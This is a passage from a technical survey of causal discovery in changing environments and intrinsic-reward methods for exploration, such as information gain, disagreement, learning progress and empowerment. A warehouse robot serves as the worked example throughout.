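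Step 6 covers cases where C connects to both A and B, so the tests in step 5 cannot determine the direction. This happens if the wings differ both in how many doors the guards leave unlocked and in how well the latches work. If A causes B, P(A) and P(B | A) should vary independently from wing to wing, while P(B) and P(A | B) usually vary together because each combines both of the original mechanisms. CD-NOD scores the dependence in each direction and chooses the direction with the lower score. If both scores are high, it infers a hidden common cause that varies with C and leaves the direction undetermined.

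CD-NOD does not assume that mechanisms take a particular form, such as linear. But an agent on its first day in a new wing would struggle to use it, because measuring whether two mechanisms vary together takes many wings or a long record. Each independence test also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. If two variables are connected and neither one's mechanism changes, CD-NOD can determine the direction between them only when other arrows in the graph imply it.

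### Speed of adaptation as a clue

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a different test, in which a learner judges which causal model is correct by how fast each one adapts after a change. The correct model should adapt faster if it has fewer parameters to relearn. They presented this as a way to use changes in the data as a training signal instead of treating them as a nuisance.

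In their main demonstration, A and B each had ten possible values, and A caused B. They trained a model for each direction on plentiful data and then changed P(A). The causal model had to relearn 9 parameters, while the reversed model had to relearn 99. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The difference in speed was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. It vanished with enough data because both models can eventually fit the new distribution. An agent would therefore learn more about causal direction from many short encounters with change than from one long encounter.

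Bengio and colleagues used the speed of adaptation to decide whether A causes B. They gave the learner a belief, between 0 and 1, that it does. After each change, they compared how well the two models predicted the new data while adapting, and shifted the belief towards the better one. The learner did not need to know which variable had changed. They noted that the advantage would be smaller if P(B | A) changed instead of P(A), and suggested that this would favour information-gathering actions that change very few mechanisms.

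*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) found that the idea does not always hold. Adaptation speed depends mainly on how far the model's parameters have to move, and the number of parameters that move is a poor estimate of that distance. For binary variables, the distance is the sum of the squared changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the door example, raising P(A=1) from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a distance of 1.9 for the causal model and 4.8 for the reversed one, which favors the causal model. Le Priol and colleagues proved that when the cause changes, the reversed model's distance is at least K times the causal model's, where K is the number of values each variable can take.

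The result can differ when something acts on the effect. Suppose an engineer fits a motor that opens 90 per cent of doors, whether or not they are locked, and half the doors are still unlocked. The causal model has to change only P(B=1 | A=0), from 0.2 to 0.9, a distance of 12.8. The reversed model has to change all three of its numbers, but the total distance is only 10.6, so it starts closer to the new situation and may adapt faster.

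In Le Priol and colleagues' experiments with variables that took 20 values, the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect, at least under one common way of generating the probabilities. The causal model was still faster on average across equal numbers of changes to causes and effects. An agent could therefore use adaptation speed as a clue over many varied changes, but should not trust it after a single change. Perry and colleagues' result does not have this weakness, because it depends on which probabilities change and not on how quickly a learner adjusts to them.

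### Tracking separate changes during a task

CD-NOD analyses a stored data set, but a robot has to keep acting while conditions change. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022) addressed this with FANS-RL in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*. FANS-RL learns separate hidden *change factors*, such as one for floor friction and another for motor strength, and learns which parts of the state each factor affects. Earlier agents usually used a single set of numbers to summarise everything that had changed.

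Each part of the next state follows a rule of the form

sᵢ′ = fᵢ(relevant parts of s, relevant parts of a, relevant change factors, noise)

with s for the state and a for the action, as before. The agent first collects some experience and learns the rules, together with the causal graph that determines which inputs are relevant. It then keeps the graph fixed, updates its estimates of the change factors as it acts, and uses them in choosing actions. On simulated control and robot-arm tasks, it earned more reward than earlier methods.

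Feng and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the method can recover the arrows between states, actions and reward, and can show which parts of the state are subject to change. The method generally cannot recover the change factors. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no variable affects another within the same time step. A change factor can switch off an arrow in the graph but cannot add one. The method also assumes that sudden changes happen at known times, and its guarantees do not hold if the agent learns from camera images.

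Another drawback of FANS-RL for the proposal is that it chooses actions using only the parts of the state and the change factors that eventually affect the reward. This makes the agent more efficient at its current task, but a robot that delivers boxes only in the east wing would ignore a change in the west-wing locks. Latent learning is meant to keep knowledge of such changes.

In *Tackling Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning via Causal-Origin Representation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) relaxed the assumption of a fixed graph. They argue that a small change can spread along causal links until many observations look different, so an agent should trace the change back to its origin. Their agent treats a changing environment as a shifting mixture of stable ones and combines the arrows from all of them into one graph. It selectively updates one network for the stable part of this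 graph and updates a second network all the time.

The agent decides when to update the stable part by monitoring the error in its predictions of future reward. This error is convenient to use because most reinforcement learning agents already compute it. But it may not reflect a change that does not yet affect the reward, so an agent built to learn things before it needs them would have to monitor its other predictions too.

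### Work in 2026

A robot that works from camera pixels first has to find variables such as the lock. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) gives conditions under which changes in the data are enough to recover both the hidden variables and the causal arrows between them. Its method, iCReN, also covers effects that happen between one observation and the next. This matters to a robot that takes one picture a second, because a push, the movement of a latch and the opening of a door may all happen between two pictures.

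The learner needs an observed label, such as the time of day or the wing, that goes with changes in the random influences on the hidden variables. Under a single set of conditions, different hidden causes could produce the same images, but fewer could also explain how the images differ across labels. On simulated data, Yamada and colleagues accurately recovered the hidden variables and both kinds of arrow. On real data, they tested forecasting and found the learned variables useful.

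The method recovers the variables but not their order or scale, so the robot might learn that "variable 3" affects "variable 7" without learning that variable 3 is the lock. The method also requires that only the random influences change, while the rules connecting the variables stay the same, and it assumes no further hidden common causes. It could therefore suit a wing where guards lock doors more often, but not one where a new type of lock works differently.

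**Causal accounts of drift.** Researchers who study streams of data call changes in the distribution *concept drift*. They usually distinguish a change in the inputs, P(x), from a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, P(y | x). Barboza and colleagues argue that the second category combines changes with different causes, and they propose a classification based on which part of the causal model has changed:

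- *Exogenous drift* affects a variable with no observed causes, as when guards lock more doors.
- *Endogenous drift* alters how one variable affects another, as when worn wheels make the same motor command produce a weaker push.
- *Target drift* is endogenous drift in the variable the agent is trying to predict, such as whether a door opens.
- *Confounder drift* affects a common cause of an input and the outcome.
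- *Structural drift* adds or removes arrows, as when the doors begin to require a key card.

The robot can use this classification to decide how much of its model to keep. If its wheels are worn, it has to relearn how motor commands produce pushes, but it can keep what it knows about how a push of a given strength opens a door. In Barboza and colleagues' simulations, the different types of drift produced different patterns in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcome, and in a classifier's accuracy. But the researchers generated each change themselves, so they already knew its type, and they did not build a detector that could identify the type from the data alone.

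**Planning before the change is known.** An agent often has to act before it knows what has changed. The agent in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* can do so because of its joint belief about the state and the shift. If the state is otherwise certain, each observation updates that belief by the rule

new probability of a shift ∝ old probability × probability of the observation under that shift

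Suppose the robot gives a 1 per cent chance that a door is now locked, and that an unlocked door sticks on 5 per cent of pushes. The probability that the door is locked rises to 17 per cent after one failed push, 80 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The robot can therefore begin planning another route before it is sure.

The calculation depends on which explanations the robot considers. If a door that sticks once tends to stay stuck, three failures are much weaker evidence of a lock, and trying a neighbouring door would be more useful than pushing again. If the robot has never considered that a door might be too heavy, it may become nearly certain of the wrong explanation.

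Even a perfectly measured change in probabilities can leave the underlying shift uncertain. The paper's example is a fair coin that begins to land heads three times in four, which two different alterations could explain. Similarly, if the share of locked doors rises from one half to three quarters, the guards may have locked half of the open doors, or they may have locked all of the open doors and unlocked half of those already locked. The robot can't distinguish these possibilities from overall counts, but it could by checking doors that it remembers as locked.

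### When the assumptions fail

Many mechanisms can differ at once in a new building, including the locks, door weights, floors and lighting. If both A and B have changed, comparing two places no longer shows which one causes the other. CD-NOD, which compares how mechanisms vary, may still help, but only if they vary independently over many places. A renovation that replaces both the locks and the hinges of the same doors violates that condition.

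Perry and colleagues partly solve this problem by comparing environments two at a time. Suppose the east and west wings differ only in their locks, while the west and north wings differ only in their hinges. Both mechanisms vary in data merged from all three wings, but only one changes in each of these two comparisons. For each candidate graph, their method counts the mechanism changes it would require across all pairs of environments. They proved that the true graph always has the lowest count, and that with enough sparsely changing environments it is very likely to be the only graph that does. An exploring agent could use this method by moving to places that differ only slightly from those it knows, if it can identify them.

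Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. Barboza and colleagues describe a hospital where severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 40 to 50 per cent in severe ones. Doctors treat 20 per cent of mild cases and 80 per cent of severe ones. If the share of severe cases rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the recovery rate among treated patients falls from 70 to 56 per cent. An agent that cannot observe severity might conclude that the treatment had become less effective, although its effect on each kind of patient has not changed.

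CD-NOD can allow for a hidden common cause of this type if it stays constant within each place or varies smoothly over time, because C then captures it. It cannot allow for one that varies between patients in the same hospital. In such cases, the agent may never be able to tell from passive data whether a mechanism has changed, and may need to run an experiment. The same is true when a hidden meta state, such as which guard is on duty, switches the rules back and forth.

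Slow drift is harder to detect, because a detector that compares present errors with recent ones gradually adjusts to it. Suppose the hinges rust and the failure rate rises by one percentage point a week. The usual error in the CUSUM formula rises too, so the score may never reach the alarm level, even after the failure rate has climbed from 5 to 57 per cent in a year. The test in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* is designed to respond only to abrupt changes. Comparing today's errors with those from months ago would reveal the rust, but would also pick up harmless seasonal changes.

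CD-NOD handles slow drift better because it uses time as a variable and need not divide the record into periods before and after a change. An agent could run it occasionally on its stored experience and use a faster detector in between. *ε-WM* suggests that adapting at two speeds can work, at least for prediction. On four data sets, its error was lower than that of all ten models it was compared with. It beat the closest one by 6.6 to 36.2 per cent, depending on the data and on how recently conditions had changed. However, lower prediction error does not show that the model has found the cause of the drift. For example, a robot could learn to predict that rusty doors will stay shut without learning that oil would open them.

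## Choosing which unfamiliar region to visit

Suppose the warehouse robot has an hour to spare after its deliveries. It could return to the west wing, which it has seen only once, or try the basement, where it has never been. It could also go to the guards' lounge, where a broken television shows static that never repeats. The robot needs an intrinsic reward that leads it to the places where it can improve its world model most. Six kinds of intrinsic reward are common, and each can send an agent to the wrong place.

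### Visit counts and prediction error

The simplest reward depends on how often the agent has done something before. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, give a typical form:

reward = 1 / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, so the hundredth push on a door earns a tenth as much as the first. Counting takes little compute, requires no world model, and spreads the agent's visits over the whole building. But the reward doesn't depend on whether there is anything to learn in a place. Each new picture of static in the lounge is a state with a count near zero, so the robot could earn this reward there indefinitely. Counts also don't reflect changes in the building, so a door that the robot has pushed 1,000 times earns almost nothing, even if the guards changed its lock yesterday.

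An agent can instead reward itself for *prediction error*:

reward = −log p(s′ | s, a)

where p is the probability that the world model gave to the state that followed, s′. The reward is large when the model considered the outcome unlikely, so a familiar door becomes rewarding again as soon as it stops opening. The drawback is that no amount of data lets a model predict static. The error in the lounge stays high, and the robot keeps watching. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*.

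### What one more trial can teach

The problem arises because prediction error combines reducible uncertainty with noise. Suppose the robot has tossed a fair coin about 1,000 times and has never tried a certain door. It considers every probability of the door opening, from 0 to 1, equally likely (a uniform prior). Its best forecast is 50 per cent in both cases, and the uncertainty of each forecast, measured by its entropy, is

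H(0.5) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

An agent that seeks prediction error therefore expects as much reward from one more toss as from the first push. Information gain distinguishes the two. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, write it as a difference:

expected information gain = total uncertainty − uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true probabilities

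If the robot knew that the door opens with probability p, its remaining uncertainty would be H(p), which averages 0.72 bits over all values of p from 0 to 1. For the coin, the robot is already nearly sure that p is within a few percentage points of 0.5, where H(p) is almost exactly 1 bit.

| | Total uncertainty | Would remain if the robot knew p | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, about 1,000 tosses | 1 bit | 0.9993 bits | 0.0007 bits |
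| Door, never tried | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

By this measure, the push is worth almost 400 times as much as the toss. The push's value falls as the robot learns. If the door opens on each of the first ten pushes, an eleventh would yield only about 0.05 bits, so the robot would soon learn more elsewhere.

As a reward after an observation, information gain is the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after it:

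reward = KL[p(θ | data so far, new observation) ‖ p(θ | data so far)]

where θ stands for the parameters of the world model, such as the door's probability of opening. An agent can calculate this exactly for a coin or a door. For a neural network with millions of parameters, it has to approximate, and the characteristic failure of information gain comes from approximations that let noise back in. VIME, which *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes as rewarding information gain about learned dynamics, is an early example of an approximate method. Kim and colleagues considered such methods impractical for modern networks, because the agent has to maintain a probability distribution over all the parameters.

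### Disagreement between models

A cheaper approximation uses the comparison of several models that can separate noise from lack of knowledge. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), the agent trains a group of models on its experience and receives the variance of their predictions as its reward:

reward = [(μ₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ_K − μ̄)²] / (K − 1)

where μ₁ to μ_K are the predictions of the K models and μ̄ is their average. Suppose five models give an untried door a 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of opening. The variance is 0.073. If their forecasts for the coin are 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 per cent, the variance is only 0.00005.

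Sekar and colleagues built this reward into an agent called Plan2Explore. An agent that rewards itself for prediction error discovers how surprising a place is only after going there, by which time the place is already less surprising. Plan2Explore looks ahead:

1. It learns a world model from camera images.
2. It trains five small models to predict a compact description of the next image.
3. It imagines sequences of actions inside the world model and learns a policy that leads to states where the five models disagree.
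4. It follows that policy in the real environment, adds the new data, and repeats.

The researchers tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot body walk, with three runs of each. The agent first explored without any task reward. The researchers then gave it a reward function, and it learned each task inside its world model without further experience. Overall, it almost matched an agent that had received the task reward throughout. It also did better than a version that could not plan how to reach distant uncertain states.

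In another test, an agent collected data only while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. It then did no better than random exploration at running backwards or flipping over. Plan2Explore did well on all these tasks. This suggests that if the warehouse robot collects data only on delivery routes, that data may be of little use when its job changes.

Sekar and colleagues expected disagreement to fade even for noise, because with enough data every model should settle on the average outcome. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the models did not converge on noisy objects, and the agent kept watching those objects. Disagreement would also fail to send the robot back to a familiar door whose lock has changed, because models trained on the same outdated data make the same outdated prediction.

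### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who began publishing on curious machines in 1990, proposed rewarding an agent for improvement instead of error. This is *learning progress*, and one common form is

reward = error of an older model − error of the current model

on the same data. For the coin, both models are equally bad, so the reward is near zero. For a door that the robot has started to understand, the current model is better and the reward is positive. Once the robot has learned all it can, the reward returns to zero.

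The difficulty is choosing how old the older model should be. If it is only one update behind, the two models are nearly identical and the reward is too weak to guide the agent. If it is far behind, the agent may go on earning reward in places where it has nothing left to learn, and keeping many past versions of a network takes a lot of memory. Kim and colleagues' solution, γ-Progress, keeps one older model and moves it slowly towards the current one:

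older model ← γ × older model + (1 − γ) × current model

With γ = 0.9995, the value they used, the older model is an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates.

They tested this in a simulated room where the agent could not move but could turn to look at different objects. In the mixed room, one object stood still, one moved back and forth, one moved at random, and one behaved like an animal or person, for example by chasing another object or playing peekaboo. The noisy room had three random objects and one lifelike one. They repeated the test with eight versions of the lifelike behaviour. The table shows how well each agent's world model performed relative to that of an agent that looked around at random, which would score 1.

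| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Behaviours for which the agent fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, slowly moving older model | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress, older model one update behind | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

In the noisy room, three of the five curious agents did worse than an agent that looked around at random. The learning-progress agent with the more recent model avoided the noise but showed no clear preference between objects for seven of the eight behaviours.

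The size of γ-Progress's lead is uncertain. The standard errors of its two scores were 3.57 and 5.29, and the researchers used the best five of ten runs. The comparison may also be unfair to disagreement, which used only three models because of memory limits, while Plan2Explore used five. All the agents received the objects' exact positions, so they did not have to interpret images.

Learning progress also relies on future improvement resembling recent improvement, a weakness that this experiment would not show. This makes the reward more useful for deciding whether to stay somewhere than for deciding where to go first. The robot has no record of improvement in a basement it has never entered, so the reward cannot help it choose between the basement and another unvisited floor.

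### Empowerment

*Empowerment* rewards the agent for being where its actions matter. For a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′. It measures how much the choice of action determines what happens, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose the robot stands in a hall with four exits and can reliably go through any of them. Its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two exits are locked, trying either leaves it in the hall. It then has three possible outcomes, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. On an oily floor where it slides in a random direction whatever it does, its empowerment is zero.

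Empowerment also solves the noisy-television problem, because the robot can't control the static and so gets no reward for watching it. The robot would get a large reward for finding a key card, because the card gives it more places to go. But empowerment depends on how much control an agent has in a state, not on how much it is learning there. A robot in a hall with four open exits can get the full 2 bits of reward at every step without leaving the hall. Empowerment is also hard to calculate when there are many states and actions.

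### Exploring when something has changed

These rewards can also respond to change. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction error both to detect changes and to direct the agent towards them. Their agent has one model that predicts its next observation and another that predicts its task reward. It maximises a weighted sum:

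total reward = α × observation error + β × reward error + (1 − α − β) × task reward

When the world is familiar, the agent's prediction errors are small and it concentrates on its task. After a change, the errors rise and exploring brings more reward than usual. To reduce the noisy-television problem, the agent predicts a summary of each image instead of its pixels. It learns the summary partly by working out which action it took between two images. This favours features that its actions affect, so the summary would mostly leave out static.

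The researchers tested this method in Jelly Bean World, a simulated landscape where an agent earned 1 point for each green item it collected and lost 1 for each red one. Every 500,000 steps in a 2-million-step run, they abruptly rotated the agent's view by 90 degrees or swapped the colours of the items and background. A standard learning agent failed after the colour swap but recovered at once when the original colours returned. The reactive agent, with α = 0.85 and β = 0, adapted quickly to the new colours.

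The reported p-values, about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for rotation and 3 × 10⁻¹² for the colour swap, probably overstate the evidence. They come from many reward measurements taken during only five runs, and measurements from the same run are not independent. The result also depended on α. The agent explored little or not at all when α was too low, and did nothing but explore when α was too high.

A second experiment supports timing exploration to changes. DQN, another common learning method, failed whenever the rewards for red and green swapped, partly because it explored less over time and partly because it kept learning from outdated experience. It recovered from abrupt swaps when the researchers restarted exploration at each change and shortened its memory, but this required telling the agent when the changes would happen.

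The changes in Jelly Bean World affected everything the agent saw, so it encountered them wherever it was. A warehouse robot may have to visit another area to discover a change. If the guards change the west-wing locks while the robot is working in the east wing, its prediction error stays low, so nothing triggers exploration.

A model that allows for change can fill this gap. Suppose the robot finds a door unlocked and believes there is a 5 per cent chance each week that the guards will lock it if it is unlocked, or unlock it if it is locked. Pushing the door again would show whether it is locked. The expected information gain from that push is zero immediately after the first check, 0.29 bits after one week and 0.91 bits after ten. Because the expected gain grows, the robot has a reason to check again before anything goes wrong. A reward based on visit counts would be as low after ten weeks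 as on the first day.

### Should an agent avoid surprise?

All but one of these rewards can lead an agent towards things it cannot yet predict. *Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, starts from the opposite idea. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, explain that agents maintain themselves by staying in states that minimise surprise, defined as

surprise = −log P(o)

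where o is what the agent observes. This has the same form as prediction error, but the agent tries to make it small. A living body stays alive by keeping its temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range, and for such a body extreme values are surprising. A robot that expects to have a charged battery would likewise act to keep it charged.

Critics object that an agent that only minimised surprise should go into a dark, silent room and stay there, because no place is more predictable. This is known as the *dark-room problem*. The robot, for example, would stay in a cupboard, where it could predict every observation perfectly, and stop delivering boxes.

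Active inference has two answers. The first is that P(o) includes the agent's preferences. A robot whose model says that it usually sees open doors and delivered boxes would find endless darkness very surprising. The second is that, when planning, the agent minimises *expected free energy*, which also gives credit for information:

expected free energy = expected surprise relative to preferences − expected information gain

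Suppose the robot's preferences give an open door a probability of 0.7, a locked door 0.2 and darkness 0.1. In the cupboard, it expects only darkness, which has a surprise of 3.32 bits, and no information gain. The untried door is equally likely to be open or locked, so the expected surprise there is 1.42 bits. Subtracting the information gain of 0.28 bits leaves 1.14 bits, which is lower than the cupboard's 3.32, so the robot goes to the door.

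If the agent's preferences gave all three observations the same probability, the expected surprise would be the same in both places, and the agent would choose the door for its information gain alone. But if they gave darkness 0.9 and each of the other outcomes 0.05, the cupboard would score 0.15 and the door 4.04, so the agent would stay in the cupboard. The reply to the dark-room objection therefore works only if the designer supplies suitable preferences or the agent learns them.

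Sajid and colleagues also point out that most reinforcement learning methods need a setting to balance task reward against curiosity, such as α above, while active inference measures both in the same units. They acknowledge that the strength of the agent's prior beliefs plays a similar role, so the designer still has to choose how strong the agent's preferences are.

Researchers compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learning agents in simulations on a small grid called FrozenLake. One was a standard agent that sometimes acted at random, and the other kept probabilities for rival models of the environment. All three performed adequately when the environment stayed the same, but the researchers report that the active inference agent's planning gave it an advantage when the environment changed. When there was no reward, the active inference agent and the agent with rival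 models sought information, but the standard agent did not. This difference seems to come from tracking uncertainty, which an agent can do without the rest of active inference.

### Comparing novelty, information gain and empowerment

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested three of these rewards on a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent started in a corner room and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. Novelty depended on how rarely the agent had visited a state, information gain on how much a move was expected to change its predictions, and empowerment on how much control it had over the next state.

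The first agent kept a table of its position, its direction and the results of its moves. In five runs of 10,000 steps for each reward, it explored most thoroughly when rewarded for information gain. It also died many times, because it kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how it would slide, and often slid into lava. When rewarded for empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it recognised them, so it discovered more states per death.

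Information gain did not solve the noisy-television problem here, probably in part because of how the agent learned. After the agent saw the result of a move once, its table gave that result a probability of about 99 per cent, so one try on ordinary floor taught it almost everything. On ice, the results varied, so each slide continued to change the table. The gain from ice does fall with experience, but a short run may end, or the agent may die, before it becomes negligible.

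The second agent used Dreamer, which learns a world model from images and trains inside it. Over a million steps, the empowerment agent explored its whole starting room but still could not get through the gap. Adding information gain to empowerment helped again, but less than before.

The researchers then trained Dreamer agents in four simpler environments, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They later gave the agents a task reward in new layouts. Agents trained with novelty or information gain did better in predictable environments, and those trained with empowerment did better in random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as either alone.

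Each reward failed in a characteristic way:

- The novelty agent saw the least variety. Small changes inside its own world model made familiar places count as new, so it could earn reward by going back and forth between a few states.
- The information-gain agent watched randomly moving walls and seldom reached the goal, even though its observations were varied.
- In predictable environments, the empowerment agent settled in a "comfort zone" away from walls and lava. Where objects moved at random, standing still no longer kept its options open, so it roamed.

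The Dreamer agent's fixation on moving walls is understandable given how it estimated information gain. It used the surprise measure that Zollicoffer and colleagues used to detect changes. This measures how much an image reveals about the current state, rather than how much the agent has learned about the rules of its world, and a random image reveals something new every time. The result is therefore evidence against a convenient substitute for information gain, but provides little evidence about exact information gain.

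### Children, adults and agents in the same game

A study of people offers another way to judge these rewards. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, PNAS, November 2026) compared 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults with artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players can gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some discoveries depend on others, because a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

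The people played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. On average, children took over 1,300 actions and adults over 2,700. The researchers also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. The first reward was for visiting varied states, the second for reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations (which approximates information gain), and the third directly for making discoveries in the game. Other agents acted at random.

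Adults outperformed both kinds of curious agent on every measure of exploration. The agents rewarded for approximate information gain did better than those rewarded for variety on all measures but one, and about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. Random agents did worst on almost every measure. The agents played for a million steps, about 370 times the average adult's total. But the people already had a lifetime of experience, and most had played video games before.

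The researchers then calculated how well each player's behaviour scored on three quantities. One was the entropy of the states the player visited:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Another was empowerment, as defined above, estimated from the results of the player's own actions and summed over states. For information gain, they used the growth of log(1 + N) for each action in each state, where N is the number of tries. The first try adds about 70 times as much as the hundred-and-first. This measure is closer to a visit count than to the information gain in the coin example, because it gives no less credit for random outcomes than for learnable ones.

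In adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with progress in the game. In children, progress was consistently related to entropy and empowerment, but only weakly to information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, which raised their information gain without producing discoveries. The link with information gain may also be unreliable. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the earlier preprint of the study, found no significant link in adults either.

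Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment grew steadily. The researchers therefore propose that an agent should first seek variety and later seek control. This is plausible, but the correlations don't show that people were pursuing either quantity. A player who makes a pickaxe can reach new states and do more things, so progress raises both entropy and empowerment. The study also didn't train an agent on empowerment, because calculating it would have taken too much computing power.

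The agents rewarded for variety showed less of it, by the researchers' measure, than the other trained agents. The researchers counted a tree as the same thing wherever it stood, while the agents' reward also counted differences irrelevant to the game. An agent with a sensible formula can therefore still explore badly if it divides the world into the wrong states. The warehouse robot has the same problem if it treats every change of light on a door as a new situation.

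Human exploration is also an imperfect model for machines. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues compared four algorithms as accounts of human behaviour, including one that seeks novelty and one that seeks information gain, and identified novelty as a driver. If people are drawn to things partly because they are new, a robot that copies them could also be somewhat prone to exploring noise.

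### What speaks for each reward

In principle, information gain is the best criterion for an agent meant to correct its causal model, because it measures how much the agent would learn from a visit. It is practical when the uncertain part of the model is small, such as whether each of fifty doors is locked. With a large neural network, disagreement between models is more practical for choosing a destination, since the agent can calculate it before leaving. This method needs enough models that the agent doesn't mistake noise for gaps in its knowledge.

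Learning progress has the strongest experimental support in noisy environments. It is useful for deciding whether to stay in a region or leave, once the agent has some data from it. Prediction error is a poor way to choose new places to visit, but it is good for detecting when the model is wrong about a familiar place, and most agents with a world model already compute it. Visit counts are a reasonable choice when computing power is scarce, the same states recur, and the environment changes little.

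Empowerment is most useful alongside a reward for learning, especially where random events could harm the robot. Empowerment also favours finding objects that open up further exploration, such as a key card. Active inference suits a designer who can say which outcomes the robot should prefer and how strongly.

A warehouse robot could use disagreement to choose the basement, learning progress to decide when to leave it, and prediction error to notice that an east-wing door no longer opens. Its uncertainty about each lock would still need to grow with time, or it would have no reason to revisit the west wing. None of these rewards specifically targets uncertain causal links, so the robot could choose the right room and still spend its hour there on uninformative experiments.

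## Designing experiments that reveal cause and effect

On its first trips to the basement, the warehouse robot finds a pump, a water tank and an alarm. On most visits, either the pump is running, the tank is full and the alarm is sounding, or the pump is off, the water is low and the alarm is silent. The pump may be filling the tank, and the high water may be setting off the alarm. But the pump could also be a drainage pump that starts when the tank is full. More visits would show the robot the same pattern, so it still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

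When the robot goes to the basement, it intervenes on one variable, its own position, so it can learn what depends on that position. To learn how the pump, the water and the alarm affect one another, it has to set one of them itself.

### Setting the middle of a chain

Three causal graphs fit what the robot has seen:

- pump → water → alarm: the pump fills the tank, and high water sets off the alarm.
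- pump ← water → alarm: a full tank starts a drainage pump and also sets off the alarm.
- pump ← water ← alarm: a fire alarm opens a valve that fills the tank, and a full tank starts a drainage pump.

In all three, the pump and the alarm are independent once the robot knows the water level, so independence tests on data from the basement can't tell the graphs apart. (Watching does rule out pump → water ← alarm, because the pump and the alarm would then vary independently when the robot ignored the water.)

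Each graph predicts a different set of responses if the robot intervenes:

| Causal graph | Robot sets the pump | Robot sets the water level | Robot sets the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| pump → water → alarm | Water and alarm respond | Only the alarm responds | Nothing responds |
| pump ← water → alarm | Nothing responds | Pump and alarm respond | Nothing responds |
| pump ← water ← alarm | Nothing responds | Only the pump responds | Water and pump respond |

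A single intervention on the middle variable, the water, can orient both arrows. Suppose the robot fills the tank from a hose, and the alarm sounds but the pump stays off. The water must affect the alarm. It doesn't affect the pump, so the arrow between those two must run from the pump to the water.

If the robot initially considers the three graphs equally likely, setting the water level gives it log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. Setting the pump or the alarm gives it only 0.92 bits on average, because two of the graphs predict the same result, and observing the basement again without changing anything gives it no information.

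Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents in Open-ended Worlds* that the data determine a causal graph uniquely if, for every arrow, some experiment sets exactly one of its two ends. Setting the water level meets this condition for both arrows. If the robot set the pump and the water level together, it would learn nothing about the direction of the arrow between them, because it would have fixed both values itself.

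The rule gives a sufficient condition, so fewer experiments are sometimes enough. If the robot had started the pump and heard the alarm, it would have had its answer without experimenting on the water, but it could not have known this in advance. The rule also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones, and that the robot can set one variable without disturbing the others. A hose that splashed the alarm's wiring would violate the second assumption.

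### One causal graph for each condition

The paper by Zhao and colleagues is the published version of *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*. Its agent has to learn which causal links exist and when they hold, since pushing a door doesn't open it when it's locked.

A *meta-causal graph* is a collection of causal graphs, one for each meta state, and a rule that assigns every observed state x to a meta state u = C(x). Each graph is a table M_u of ones and zeros, in which M_u[i, j] = 1 if variable i directly causes variable j. Any two graphs must differ by at least one arrow. Zhao and colleagues assume that the collection never changes, so causal relations only seem to change because the agent sees a small part of the world at a time. In *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues develop a related idea in which an agent's own actions, or tipping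 points in the environment, can switch the causal graph.

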